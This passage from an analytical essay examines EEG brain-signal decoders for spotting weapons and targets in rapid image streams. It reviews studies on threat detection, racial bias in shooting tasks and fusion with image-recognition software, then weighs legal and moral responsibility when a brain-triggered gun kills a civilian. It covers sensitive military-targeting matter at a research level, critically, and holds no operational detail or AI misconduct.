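Lookalikes cause false alarms, but officers can also miss a real threat because it doesn't look like one. Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues tested this in *Through A Scanner Quickly* with 12 working airport security officers at Sandia National Laboratories. The officers viewed pieces of baggage X-rays at ten a second, in bursts of 50, and said after each burst whether they had seen a threat. Of the 100 bursts, 60 contained one of two types of weapon, which the researchers don't name. One type has a standard appearance and the other varies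 a great deal. The other 40 bursts included an X-ray of one of the same bags with the weapon removed.

The table shows how often officers reported a threat.

| What the burst contained | Bags seen from above | Bags seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon with a standard appearance | 98% | 65% |
| Weapon with a variable appearance | 39% | 32% |
| No weapon | 25% | 28% |

The officers reported a threat only slightly more often when the burst contained a variable weapon than when it contained none, even though they were professionals and the Transportation Security Administration had rated all the bags as easy.

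The EEG showed the same pattern. Weapons with a standard appearance evoked a P300 compared with the same bags without the weapon, but variable weapons evoked no detectable difference. The simplest explanation is that officers didn't notice most of the variable weapons, so the averaged EEG came largely from misses. Trumbo and colleagues add that even an officer who correctly reported a threat may have been reacting to another picture in the burst. The result therefore doesn't show how the brain responds to an unusual weapon that someone has recognised. A system that relied on the P300 would still have missed most of the variable weapons.

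The speed of the stream may explain part of the problem, because the officers couldn't look around each picture as they can at a checkpoint. Police officers seem to depend on looking around. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews a study in which elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71% during the encounter.

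A rifle has a familiar outline, while a homemade bomb can look like a cooking pot. A decoder might therefore flag a herder carrying a rifle and miss a fighter carrying a bomb.

### Race, dress and the state of the viewer

Viewers' expectations of what a threat looks like can include the person as well as the weapon. Psychologists study this with a video task in which a man appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and the participant must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Participants are typically more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men.

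In *Event-related potentials and the decision to shoot*, Correll, Urland and Ito (2006) recorded EEG during this task and looked at two responses that come before most of the P300. The P2 is a positive voltage at about 200 milliseconds, which researchers link to sustained attention. The N2 is a negative voltage between about 200 and 350 milliseconds, which they link to holding back a response. Guns evoked a larger P2 and a smaller N2 than harmless objects did, and Black men evoked the same pattern relative to White men. Participants who showed a stronger racial difference mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men relative to unarmed White men.

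This matters for decoders because both changes make the voltage more positive. A decoder trained to separate armed from unarmed men could learn to treat a more positive voltage at these times as a sign of a gun. It would then score a picture of an unarmed Black man higher than a matching picture of an unarmed White man. The effect on a real system might be small if the P300 mostly determines the score. No known study has checked whether neural flags differ by the race or dress of the person in the picture, although researchers could check this with the kind of recordings they already make.

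Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* that the man and the object appeared together in the original study, so the EEG can't show which of them caused the difference. They instead showed non-Black students a face for a fifth of a second and then an object, which the students had to classify as a weapon or harmless. Half of the students had first written about a time when they were very angry, and the others had described their rooms.

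The students who weren't angry still showed a racial difference in the P2, but the angry students didn't, and their N2 difference appeared over a smaller area of the scalp. Race didn't affect anyone's speed or accuracy. Rivera-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore found an early brain response can differ by race while the deliberate answer doesn't. This result is less reassuring about a decoder than about people who press buttons, because a decoder could pick up the early difference without the later process that keeps it out of the answer.

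The time people have to decide also changes how the bias appears. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that with a deadline of 630 milliseconds, bias shows up more reliably in errors. With 850 milliseconds, it tends to appear in reaction times instead, so people are slower to hold fire when an unarmed man is Black, but less likely to shoot him by mistake than with the shorter deadline. The extra fifth of a second seems to be enough for some people to correct themselves, and a weapon that fired on an early response would remove that time.

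Clothing can have a similar effect on people with military training. In one experiment, 37 male cadets at a military college had to decide quickly whether to shoot when a gun or a tool appeared. They recognised guns faster and more accurately after a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress, but were also more likely to "shoot" when a tool followed it. In a region where most people dress that way, this clothing would appear in almost every image and would not help identify who was armed.

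Soldiers and police officers may not respond exactly as students do. *Oscillatory neural correlates of police firearms decision making in virtual reality* (2024) notes that studies of police decisions often test novices. But experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested police and civilians and found that participants responded faster and more accurately to armed Arab targets than to armed White ones. *Experience Does Not Equal Expertise in Recognizing Infrequent Incoming Gunfire* (Sherwin and Gaston, 2015) found that 11 expert marksmen and soldiers were not significantly better than 11 other people at recognising the sound of incoming gunfire. That study was small and used sound, so it is only weak evidence about pictures.

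Temporary changes in the viewer's body and attention matter too. In a test of 30 people, *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* found that the effect of race on shooting accuracy depended on whether the picture appeared while the heart was contracting or relaxing. Ries and colleagues found that alpha waves at the back of the head were stronger ten seconds before short runs in which people missed every target than before runs in which they caught them all. The tests show little about how fatigue would change these results over a long watch. The airport officers, for example, viewed images for only 50 seconds, in ten bursts, before they could rest for up to a minute.

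### Why a weapon doesn't settle the question

Even a decoder that identified armed people perfectly wouldn't identify the people a soldier may lawfully attack, because carrying a weapon is not the same as being a lawful target.

| | A soldier may attack | A soldier may not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a weapon | An enemy soldier on patrol | A farmer guarding goats, or an enemy soldier who is surrendering with a rifle still on his back |
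| Not carrying a weapon | An enemy radio operator | A passer-by |

The picture is usually enough to tell which row someone belongs in, but not always which column. The column is sometimes visible, as when a man raises his hands, but it often depends on what happened a minute earlier or outside the frame, as with Sharkey's herder, who had just shot a wolf.

In the footnote that gives the 5% to 12% error rates, Koecke describes the Army task as engaging only "lawful targets", meaning people with guns. But her main argument, which uses the herder as an example, depends on the difference between lawful targets and people with guns. The viewers in the Army experiment applied a visual rule, so even a perfect score would have shown only that they could apply that rule.

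A decoder might be able to sort pictures into more than two groups. Ries and colleagues mention that an operator might respond differently to empty background, civilians who aren't fighting, and insurgents. Their experiment used moving people, stationary people and moving objects. The decoders separated each group from the other two with areas under the ROC curve of 0.907, 0.914 and 0.855. These are good results, but anyone can see whether a person is moving. A decoder could separate civilians from insurgents only if the viewer could tell them apart in the same brief glimpse.

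In some places the visual rule nearly matches the legal one. Enemy tanks advancing across an empty desert are lawful targets, and viewers can learn to recognise them. A commander might have good evidence that only enemy fighters remain in a district and tell operators to look for anyone carrying a rocket launcher. The legal reasoning then comes from the commander's briefing, and the brain response only helps to apply it. If families return to the district overnight, the operators' responses will stay the same until someone changes the instruction.

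### Facts outside the picture

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is even harder for a viewer to judge by sight. If a rocket launcher is parked beside a school, the school may hold 200 children on a school day and none during the holidays. A large bomb could destroy both the launcher and the school, while a small missile might damage only the launcher. Destroying the launcher could save a town if it is about to fire, or achieve almost nothing if it has run out of rockets. All of these facts affect whether the strike would be lawful, but the image could look the same whatever they are.

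An army could give operators these facts before they start, but the decoder produces a single score for how closely a response resembles the response to a target. The score might be higher because the launcher was easier to see, the operator was more alert, or launchers had been rare that morning. A higher score doesn't mean that the military advantage is greater or that the danger to the school is smaller.

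Replacing the EEG cap with a button wouldn't be enough, because a person judging two images a second couldn't weigh these facts either. The person deciding would also need the report on the school, a description of the weapon, and time to ask whether the children had gone home.

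## Whether the brain signal adds anything to machine image recognition

Brain signals could help find things that look like targets, even though they can't show whether a strike is lawful. DARPA designed its programmes on the assumption that people did this much better than computers, which was reasonable in 2005. Barngrover made the same assumption in the sonar mine search, calling human vision "unmatched" at recognising objects. If software has caught up, an army can search its images without an EEG cap, calibration or a human viewer, and recording EEG is worthwhile only if it helps find something the software misses.

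To show that the brain signal adds something to machine image recognition, researchers have to compare software plus EEG with the same software alone, and with the same software plus a person pressing a button.

### An Army test with office objects

The Army Research Laboratory made both comparisons in a 2017 study. Eighteen people wearing EEG caps watched photographs at five a second, looking for chairs, containers, doors, posters or stairs, and pressed a button when they saw a target. Three decoders scored the EEG, and four image-recognition programs searched the same photographs.

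The researchers measured the results by average precision. They sorted the images by score, went down the list, and at each real target calculated what share of the images so far contained a target. Average precision is the average of those shares. If a list has only two targets, in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean across the five kinds of object.

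| Source | Mean average precision | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.253 | Locate the object |
| All four detectors combined | 0.309 | Locate the object |
| Best EEG decoder | 0.264 | Pick out images containing the object |
| Button presses | 0.389 | Pick out images containing the object |

These scores don't show that the viewers beat the software. A viewer only had to react to a picture with a chair in it, while a detector had to draw a box around the chair. The box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. A box twice the size of the true one would fail even if it contained the whole chair. We can compare the EEG with the button because they did the same job, and the button did much better.

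The researchers then added the viewers' responses to the four detectors. The table gives averages for five viewers.

| Added to the four detectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.309 |
| All three EEG decoders | 0.305 |
| Best EEG decoder only | 0.320 |
| Button presses | 0.322 |
| Button presses and all three EEG decoders | 0.303 |
| Button presses and best EEG decoder | 0.324 |

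With all three decoders and no button, the EEG made the result slightly worse for all five viewers, whose individual scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.308. The best decoder on its own helped, but the researchers singled it out after seeing that it scored highest, and it added only 0.002 to the score from the detectors and the button together. That combination was better than the button alone for three viewers, worse for one and the same for another.

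Even a perfect viewer would have improved the results only slightly. When the researchers simulated a viewer who always judged correctly whether a picture contained a target, adding this viewer to the detectors raised the score only to 0.385. A viewer's answer can remove false alarms from pictures without a target, but it can't correct the position of a badly placed box.

These results came from the Army's rule for combining sources, which can treat a source as partly undecided. For each score that a source gives, the rule splits its evidence into three parts:

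- Target = p
- Non-target = rⁿ
- Undecided = 1 − rⁿ − p

Here p is the source's precision at that score in earlier tests, meaning the share of its flags that were right, and r is the share of all targets it had found by that point. The number n sets the precision of a hypothetical best possible detector, which is 1 − rⁿ. The difference between that precision and p counts as undecided.

In an invented example, n is 2 and the software and the EEG decoder have both found half of the targets, but the software has a precision of 0.6 and the decoder only 0.3.

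| | Target | Non-target | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| EEG decoder | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Combined | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The computer gets the last row by multiplying each part of one source's evidence by each part of the other's, dropping the contradictory pairs (target with non-target), and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The final score is the target figure minus the non-target figure. It rises only from 0.35 to 0.36 because the decoder is mostly undecided. The rule therefore limits the damage from a weak source, but adding all three EEG decoders still lowered the Army's scores.

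In a follow-up with 15 viewers, the researchers included an early deep neural network among the detectors. Adding both the viewers' EEG signals and their button presses significantly improved average precision. But the full combination did not have a significantly larger area under the ROC curve than the combined software, or than the neural network alone. The researchers acknowledged that, because of practical problems, brain signals usually perform worse than fast image-recognition software running on graphics processors, so the premise behind DARPA's programmes was already weakening by 2017.

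### Software first, then viewers

The mine search better supports combining brain signals with machine recognition. Barngrover used 450 sonar images containing 150 inert mines. UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface* says the mines were placed in test fields in San Diego Bay. The software compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles of the image, because a mine appears as a bright patch beside a dark shadow.

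Six people first searched without the software's help, watching large pieces of the sonar images at five a second. They did poorly, probably because they had so little time to find a small mine that could be anywhere in a piece. Every viewer's results improved once the software had narrowed the search to small candidate pictures. Some viewers then did better than the software alone, while others did worse.

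The software had three settings. Stricter settings produced fewer false alarms but missed more mines.

| Software setting | Mines found by software alone | False alarms per km² | Candidates shown to viewers | Known empty pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 146 | 4,384 | 0 |
| Middle | 96% | 28 | 870 | 2,580 |
| Strict | 90% | 11 | 415 | 2,985 |

Better software can make targets too common for this method, which needs them to be rare, as the last column shows. At the strict setting, about a third of the candidates were real mines, so the researchers added 2,985 pictures they already knew were empty to bring the share of targets down to about 4%. The viewers did best at this setting, but nearly nine in ten of the pictures they watched were these added ones.

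The padding also used up the time the fast stream was supposed to save. Showing 3,400 pictures at five a second takes 11 minutes and 20 seconds. In the same time, a person could look at each of the 415 real candidates for 1.6 seconds and click on the mines. Barngrover's system used only brain responses, so the experiment can't show which method would have found more mines.

The version that combined several viewers' EEG scores with image measurements did better than both the software and the best single viewer. But its classifier was also trained on 225 extra sonar images, and the published comparison has no version trained on the image measurements alone. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra training.

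The same researcher also improved the software without using viewers. Adding measurements of shadows and distinctive image points raised the share of mines found to 89%, with about three false alarms per square kilometre. The strict setting in the EEG study found a similar share with 11 false alarms per square kilometre, although the two tests may not have used the same images.

### What current software gets wrong

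Both studies mostly used image recognition methods from before deep learning became dominant. The NGA's analysts now use tools like those in Maven. *LB-CIM*, a paper on combining satellite photographs with radar, reports that deep neural networks have substantially improved how well objects can be recognised and located in images taken from above.

Software is also fast. In *Adaptive Modality Balanced Online Knowledge Distillation for Brain-Eye-Computer based Dim Object Detection* (2024), Li, Yan and colleagues ran a standard detector over 60 drone images in three seconds. This rate of 20 images a second is twice the usual top speed for a human viewer, and an army that needs more speed can add computers.

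Detectors still have weaknesses, especially with images unlike their training data. A drone may look down from any height or angle, and *A Texture Reconstructive Downsampling for Multi-Scale Object Detection in UAV Remote-Sensing Images* warns that a general-purpose detector can perform drastically worse when applied directly to drone images. *GMG-LDefmamba-YOLO* adds that some objects in overhead images are smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, and cluttered backgrounds, changing light and partial cover make them harder to find. Cloud, haze and shadow also weaken the visual cues that detectors use.

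A human viewer doesn't necessarily make up for these weaknesses. Cloud that hides a lorry from the software also hides it from the person, and radar is a better remedy because it works through cloud and in the dark. A viewer also has little chance of finding a tiny or half-hidden soldier in a fifth of a second. In the tests by Ries and colleagues, EEG scores were lower for soldiers who were harder to see. The brain signal therefore tends to be weakest on some of the same pictures on which the software fails.

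People seem more likely to add something to machine recognition when objects are unfamiliar, since they can often work out what a strange thing is. This takes time, so a slower look without EEG would suit the problem better. At ten X-rays a second, the airport security officers missed most weapons of variable appearance.

Whether a human viewer helps against deception depends on what the enemy is trying to fool. An inflatable tank is meant to look like a tank, so it could fool both the software and a viewer who sees it for a tenth of a second. A painted pattern designed to confuse a neural network might hide a lorry from the software but leave it obvious to a person. The viewer would help in that case, because people and neural networks make different mistakes, but would also help by pressing a button, without any brain signal being recorded.

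The viewer has the clearest advantage when the software has few training examples of the target. A person can start searching for a new kind of vehicle after seeing one picture of it. *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025) uses this flexibility. Twenty students watched infrared pictures of five kinds of small object, shown at five pictures a second. A line of text specified which kind to look for, and the other four became the background.

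That advantage is shrinking, because software trained on pictures together with text can also work from a written description. Li and colleagues' ELIPformer decoder already includes such a model, and it would be useful to know how well this kind of model finds the targets without EEG.

### Recent tests that combine EEG with image recognition

Chinese universities have published many of the recent studies. Li, Yan and colleagues, from China's National University of Defense Technology, tried to find vehicles in drone images with only 30 realistic training examples, a problem that favours the human. Software drew boxes around suspicious areas, and the viewer looked at each box in turn for about half a second. An eye tracker recorded which box they were looking at, and a classifier combined the EEG with the picture inside the box.

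| Method | Average precision | Time for 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| People marking vehicles by hand | 78% | 17 minutes |
| Detector adjusted with 30 examples | 23% | 3 seconds |
| Software, eye tracker and EEG together | 89% | 4 minutes |

The combined system's lead is large, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The detector was Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, and it had learned from a public dataset before seeing the 30 examples. The combined system's classifier had first learned from the team's own pictures of model armoured vehicles. The score also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, because it averages precision over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The people had to mark the vehicles themselves, whereas the combined system started with boxes drawn by the computer. The people may therefore have lost some points for loose boxes rather than missed vehicles.

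In a separate test on the contents of the boxes, the area under the ROC curve was 0.82 for EEG alone, 0.85 for the better of two standard image networks, and 0.94 for the combined classifier. But the researchers had added artificial noise to two thirds of the test pictures, apparently after the viewers had looked at clean versions, so the EEG may have come from people who saw clearer pictures than the network was given.

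The experiment also didn't need EEG for speed. Each image stayed on the screen for three or four seconds, long enough for the viewer to press a button while looking at the right box, and the eye tracker would have shown which box they meant. A test with a button in place of the EEG cap would show whether the EEG added anything to the viewer's own answer.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, used the viewer more selectively. Their software estimated its confidence for each picture, and they kept its result when confidence was high. They used the viewer's EEG to classify the rest, roughly the least certain fifth. Eight people viewed the pictures at one per second.

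| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EEG alone | 76.8% |
| Image recognition alone | 89.9% |
| Image recognition, with EEG deciding the uncertain pictures | 92.6% |

The EEG was much worse than the software overall, but it helped where the software was unsure. If these scores are simple accuracy and the EEG decided exactly one picture in five, the overall gain of 2.7 points means it beat the software by about 13.5 points on those pictures. If its accuracy there was also 76.8%, the software's was only about 63%, not far above guessing. This is the best evidence that a brain signal can add to a fairly strong detector.

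Yang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence for using EEG instead of a button. At one picture a second, most button presses would arrive before the next picture appeared, and in the Army's desert-town test, viewers' presses seemed more accurate than the decoder. Camouflage might slow people down, but Yang and colleagues didn't give their viewers a button, so their results can't show how much accuracy the decoder lost compared with button presses.

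EEG may also help with poor-quality video. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-computer Collaborative Method for Low Quality Video Object Detection*, report that combining EEG with image recognition greatly reduced false alarms. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired deep learning model for EEG-based low-quality video target detection*, say that existing EEG decoders perform poorly on such footage. Combining the two methods may therefore compensate for weaknesses in both.

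Many researchers are more interested in improving decoders than in deciding whether to use them. Xu and colleagues sort the papers in their review by dataset, presentation method and decoding method. *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025) describes a test in which people searched satellite images for two kinds of target at once, such as civil and non-civil aircraft. The images came from DIOR, a public collection that computer scientists use to train and test object detectors. Researchers who report a decoder's accuracy on DIOR images could also run a modern detector on the same images and report its accuracy.

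### Searches that might still need EEG

The brain signal is most likely to help when the software is unsure, a person can recognise the target at a glance, and pressing a button is too slow or impossible. Few searches meet all three conditions once good software has removed the easy images.

As an invented example, suppose software searches 10,000 images and is unsure about 500, of which 100 contain targets. A person using a button could check the 500 at one a second in 8 minutes and 20 seconds. An EEG system showing ten a second would need only 50 seconds, but a fifth of the pictures would contain targets. Reducing that share to 4%, as in the mine search, would require adding 2,000 pictures without targets, which would lengthen the EEG session to 4 minutes and 10 seconds.

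The EEG would save about four minutes per search, but Columbia's calibration alone took 4 to 12 minutes. An analyst who did ten such searches in a day could calibrate once and save perhaps half an hour, but would also have to check the extra false flags. The original programmes promised to make searches several times as fast because the analyst would otherwise have had to inspect everything, but software now does most of that inspection.

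EEG could also help someone whose hands are busy, such as a driver watching a road and a camera feed, though a voice command or a foot pedal might be more reliable. A brain signal could be far more valuable to a person who can't move or speak, but that medical use doesn't justify putting EEG caps on image analysts.

Brain responses might be useful for training software. Wang (2019), in *Cortically coupled image computing*, measured people's brain responses to computer-generated pictures and turned them into a quality score, which matched people's opinions better than standard automatic measures. Wang then trained neural networks to predict the score from the picture alone. In work on vehicles, Li, Yan and colleagues also trained an image network alongside an EEG network. The image network's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.79 to 0.89, and once trained it needs only pictures.

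Some of that gain may come from the training method rather than the brain signal. The same method, in which networks learn from one another's outputs, also improved ordinary image networks in a test with no EEG. If brain responses do help, viewers could wear EEG caps only while developers build the software, not during a search.

### Keeping a human in the system for its own sake

Even if EEG rarely improves the results, an army might want it so that it can say a human took part in every detection. The fusion studies show that the human may have little effect on the results. In the Army's office-object test, the results with and without the human responses were so similar in most cases that the researchers thought the software dominated. In the system built by Yang and colleagues, the software classified roughly four in five pictures by itself, so the viewer's brain response couldn't change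 those results even if the viewer saw that the software was wrong.

Engineers could measure the human's influence by running a search normally, running it again with the EEG scores shuffled among the images, and counting how many results changed. If only 1% changed, the viewer would have had almost no effect on what the system found, even though their brain had responded to every picture.

A high number of changed results wouldn't be enough either, because noise can change results as easily as judgment can. The engineers would also have to check whether the changes were improvements, and whether the viewer agreed with them after a proper look. If the EEG made many results worse, the human would have more influence, but the system would find fewer targets or raise more false alarms than the software alone. The army would then be accepting extra mistakes to keep a human involved, when it could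 instead have the same person look at the uncertain images and answer deliberately.

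## Who is responsible for a strike the operator would not have endorsed

An army might also want a person in the system so that someone can answer for its mistakes. But it is hard to hold a person responsible if they contribute only a brain response. Suppose an operator watches images from an armed robot vehicle whose gun fires when an interface detects the operator's response to a target. A man with a rifle appears, the interface detects a response, and the gun kills him. A second later, the operator sees the rest of the scene, including the man's goats and the wolf the man had just shot. The operator says, "I would have held fire."

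In this hypothetical case, the operator, the commander, the state and the engineers who built the decoder might each bear some responsibility. We assume for now that the operator's brain responded to the man as it does to targets.

### Whether the brain response is a criminal act

To convict someone of a serious crime, prosecutors normally have to prove a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. In *Are BMI Prosthetics Uncontrollable Frankensteinian Monsters?*, Weinberger and Greenbaum cite the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic definition of an act as a willed muscle contraction. The operator sat still while the gun fired, and so didn't act under that definition.

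Deliberate use of an interface raises a similar problem. As *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) points out, someone who controls a computer by imagining things doesn't obviously engage in any conduct. The conduct might be the firing of their neurons, their mental state or the electronic activity in the device. *Neurobionic Revenge Porn and the Criminal Law* adds that the law has punished bodily actions, omissions and certain kinds of status, and that acting through an interface is none of these.

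Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that the law should widen its definition of action and treat most actions through an interface as ordinary ones. This wider definition would cover a soldier who fires a gun by imagining a button press, but it wouldn't clearly cover the operator in this case, who never willed the brain response.

In a brain-controlled speller, which also relies on the P300, the user picks a letter and attends to it, so the response carries out a choice the user has already made. The gun's operator chooses to search, but the response depends on who comes into view. The shot is more like the closing of a trap, because a person who sets a trap acts when setting it, not when someone walks into it. The operator's clearest voluntary act was therefore to put on the cap and connect the gun.

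*Brave New World* (White, 2008) considers how the International Criminal Court might handle a drone pilot with a brain interface. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, doesn't define a criminal act. Its drafters dropped the definition they had written because they couldn't agree on when a failure to act should count.

White also points out that courts have never had to settle why the law requires an act. One reason might be that nobody can prove what another person was thinking, in which case a brain recording could supply that proof. Another might be that it is unfair to punish people for their thoughts. Here a man has died, so a court would be punishing more than a thought, but it would also be punishing an operator who had no chance to stop a first reaction from causing that death.

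### Intent and recklessness at the moment of the shot

White focuses on the war crime of wilful killing, for which prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly killed someone protected by the Geneva Conventions. The Rome Statute's default standard is intent and knowledge. Other international tribunals have also accepted recklessness, but not ordinary negligence.

White thinks it may be impossible to prove that the pilot acted with intent or recklessness at the moment of the shot. The weapon might fire as soon as the pilot's brain recognised an object, before the pilot had worked out whether the person was a fighter. It might also leave the pilot no time to veto the shot.

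White bases the point about the veto on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. People flexed a wrist whenever they liked and reported when they first became aware of the intention to move. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported intention about 200 milliseconds before. Libet suggested that people could still cancel the movement in the remaining time. A weapon that fired on the earlier brain activity would leave the operator no chance to cancel.

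These experiments don't fit the case well. Libet's subjects chose when to move and had nothing to react to, and the activity he measured builds up before a movement. The P300 follows a picture, and the viewer may not be about to move. White also assumes that the pilot isn't yet conscious of the target, which is doubtful for a weapon that waits for a full P300. But his conclusion doesn't depend on Libet's experiments or on that assumption, because the operator could be fully aware of a man with a rifle and still have had no time to decide whether to shoot him.

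Prosecutors might not have won a conviction without the interface either, though. A soldier who shot the same man with an ordinary rifle, honestly believing that he was a fighter, would normally lack the intent to kill a civilian. If the soldier noticed the goats and the wolf and fired anyway, that would be evidence of guilt, but an operator using the interface never gets the chance to notice them and hold fire.

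White's argument also works less well for an operator who connects the gun intending to commit a crime. If someone drives the vehicle up to a refugee camp and searches the images for people to kill, prosecutors could prove intent from messages and witness testimony, without any brain recording. White mentions other possible charges, including intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator connects the gun in good faith.

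### The decision to connect

A person can be guilty of something that happens while they have no control, if they knowingly let themselves get into that position. Weinberger and Greenbaum give the example of a tired English driver who fell asleep and ran into a column of American soldiers. The judge held that he was guilty of driving without due care because he should have stopped when he felt drowsy. They contrast him with a Canadian, Mr Parks, who stabbed his mother-in-law to death, apparently while sleepwalking, and was acquitted.

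An operator who had seen the gun fire on farmers in training and then connected it near a village would resemble the tired driver, while one whose instructors had said the gun never made such mistakes would be closer to the sleepwalker.

Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018) reach a similar view in *Legal liabilities of BCI-users*, which applies mainly European legal principles to accidents involving brain-computer interfaces. According to a summary by INTERFACES, the research project behind the paper, they found that users will usually be responsible, even if a computer controls the harmful event. A user can be reckless or negligent just by deploying a machine when it is foreseeable that it may act unpredictably. For compensation claims they favour strict liability, under which the user pays even if not at fault. *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence* also considers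 whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the user could have taken.

These principles are harder to apply to soldiers. A soldier may have orders to connect, and White thinks operators are unlikely to know how often their weapons make mistakes. Soldiers also lawfully take risks that would be criminal for anyone else, so prosecutors would have to show that this risk was unjustified. The obvious way is to compare the gun with one that the same soldier fires by pressing a button. If the button would have been just as fast and more accurate, there was no good reason to take the risk.

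A commander is also more likely than any single operator to be responsible for a shot the operator would not have endorsed. Suppose operators would, on reflection, reject 2% of the gun's shots. An operator who fires once has a 2% chance of such a shot, but a commander whose operators fire 200 times in total should expect about four, and has less than a 2% chance of having none (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

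Under the Rome Statute, people intend a result if they know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The commander is much closer to knowing this than the operator is. Still, a commander of ordinary riflemen can also predict that some of them will shoot the wrong person. Some of the shots the operator would not have endorsed may also have been lawful. The number of such shots would matter most if the commander had a safer way to fire the same gun.

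### White's proposal and Noll's objection

White fears that if courts can't convict operators, operators will have no legal reason to avoid unreasonable risks, and states will have an incentive to develop weapons that let them escape punishment for war crimes. He wants to extend command responsibility, the rule under which superiors answer for war crimes by the people under them. He doesn't favour a ban, because it might hold back weapons that are more accurate than existing ones.

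Under that rule as it stands, prosecutors have to prove three things:

- The defendant was the offender's superior.
- The defendant knew, or had information suggesting, that subordinates were committing a war crime or about to commit one.
- The defendant didn't take appropriate measures to prevent it.

White says that proving the last two for brain-linked weapons would probably mean prosecuting officers and civilian developers with access to secret data on accuracy. He thinks it unfair to put most of the blame on operators merely because they come last in the chain of events. The cause of the strike might be a bad algorithm, a failed sensor or an unusual feature of the operator's brain.

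White cites the suppliers of the poison Zyklon B as a precedent for convicting developers. A court found them guilty because they knew it was being used to kill people. The comparison is weak because those suppliers knew about deliberate killing, whereas a developer who has seen a false alarm rate knows only that accidents will happen. A company that hid tests in which the gun fired on unarmed people would be a better candidate for prosecution. Weinberger and Greenbaum, writing about artificial limbs, doubt that a court would clearly blame an engineer or manufacturer who wasn't malicious.

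Noll agrees with White that prosecutors couldn't prove the operator's guilty state of mind, but thinks this defeats White's own remedy, command responsibility, and calls White's position self-contradictory. Command responsibility requires a subordinate capable of committing a crime. If the weapon uses the operator's brain without any conscious decision by the operator, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

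That is a good objection to using the existing rule, but some commanders could still be responsible. If the operator committed a crime by recklessly connecting the gun, the commander does have the criminal subordinate that Noll says is missing. A commander who deployed a gun knowing that it would kill civilians might also be guilty of their own crime, whatever the operator did.

White's wider proposal is close to this second route, since he wants to punish people who approve such weapons when the weapons create an unreasonable risk of war crimes. Such a rule could apply even if no subordinate was guilty. But states would have to agree on it in advance, because a court can't convict someone under a rule that didn't exist when they acted.

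The person who set the decoder's threshold might be easier to hold responsible than the operator or a distant engineer. Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but also kills more people like the herder. Whoever sets it chooses deliberately, with time to think and test results to consult. If a commander lowered the threshold before sending the vehicle into farmland, a court could examine the reasons without interpreting anyone's brain activity.

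Better information could also increase a commander's duties. Lubell and Al-Khateeb note that commanders who receive live data from soldiers' brains might be liable for some war crimes because they should have known what the soldiers were about to do. Operators' reports could have a similar effect. If several operators said they would have held fire, a commander who kept using the gun unchanged couldn't plausibly claim to be surprised by the next such death.

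### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty, and nobody has to prove what the operator or the commander was thinking. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the convention's rules.

Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule, and a reasonable mistake about a man with a rifle may not be a breach. The claim would be much easier if the weapon were unlawful, as Koecke argues. Compensation could support the man's family, but unlike a trial, it wouldn't single out the person who had ignored a warning or chosen a careless setting.

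### Moral responsibility for an unchosen response

The operator could be morally to blame without being guilty of a crime. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action or a reaction a person's own, and their theories lead to different conclusions about whether the operator is to blame.

In Harry Frankfurt's theory, responsibility depends on whether people identify with the desire that moves them. He contrasts a willing drug addict with an unwilling one, who takes the drug but wishes the craving had no power over him. The operator seems more like the unwilling addict, because they have rejected the reaction that fired the gun. But a brain response to a target isn't obviously a desire to shoot anyone. The operator's statement may also express regret at seeing a dead man, while responsibility depends on their attitude when the gun fired. An operator who wanted the gun to act on first impressions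 identified with that policy, and can be responsible for it even if they hate this result.

Frankfurt also argued that people can be responsible for something they couldn't have avoided, if they did it for their own reasons. On his view, lacking a veto wouldn't by itself excuse an operator who had already decided to kill the man and was glad the gun fired.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. To test whether a process responds to reasons, we keep it the same, change the facts, and see whether the outcome changes when it should.

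| Change to the case | What a careful soldier would do | What the operator's brain response would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| The man holds a spade | Hold fire | Weaken, but not always enough |
| The instructions now cover only rocket launchers | Hold fire | Weaken |
| The operator has heard that herders here carry rifles | Look for longer | Stay much the same, if the instructions are still to find riflemen |
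| A clinic stands behind the man | Weigh the danger to the patients | Stay much the same |

The brain response is sensitive to the man's appearance and the instructions, but hardly to other reasons for sparing him. On this theory, the operator doesn't have the right kind of control over the shot. Fischer and Ravizza would consider an earlier time, as they do with a drunk driver who can no longer respond to reasons but could before drinking. The operator could have considered the herders and the clinic before connecting the gun.

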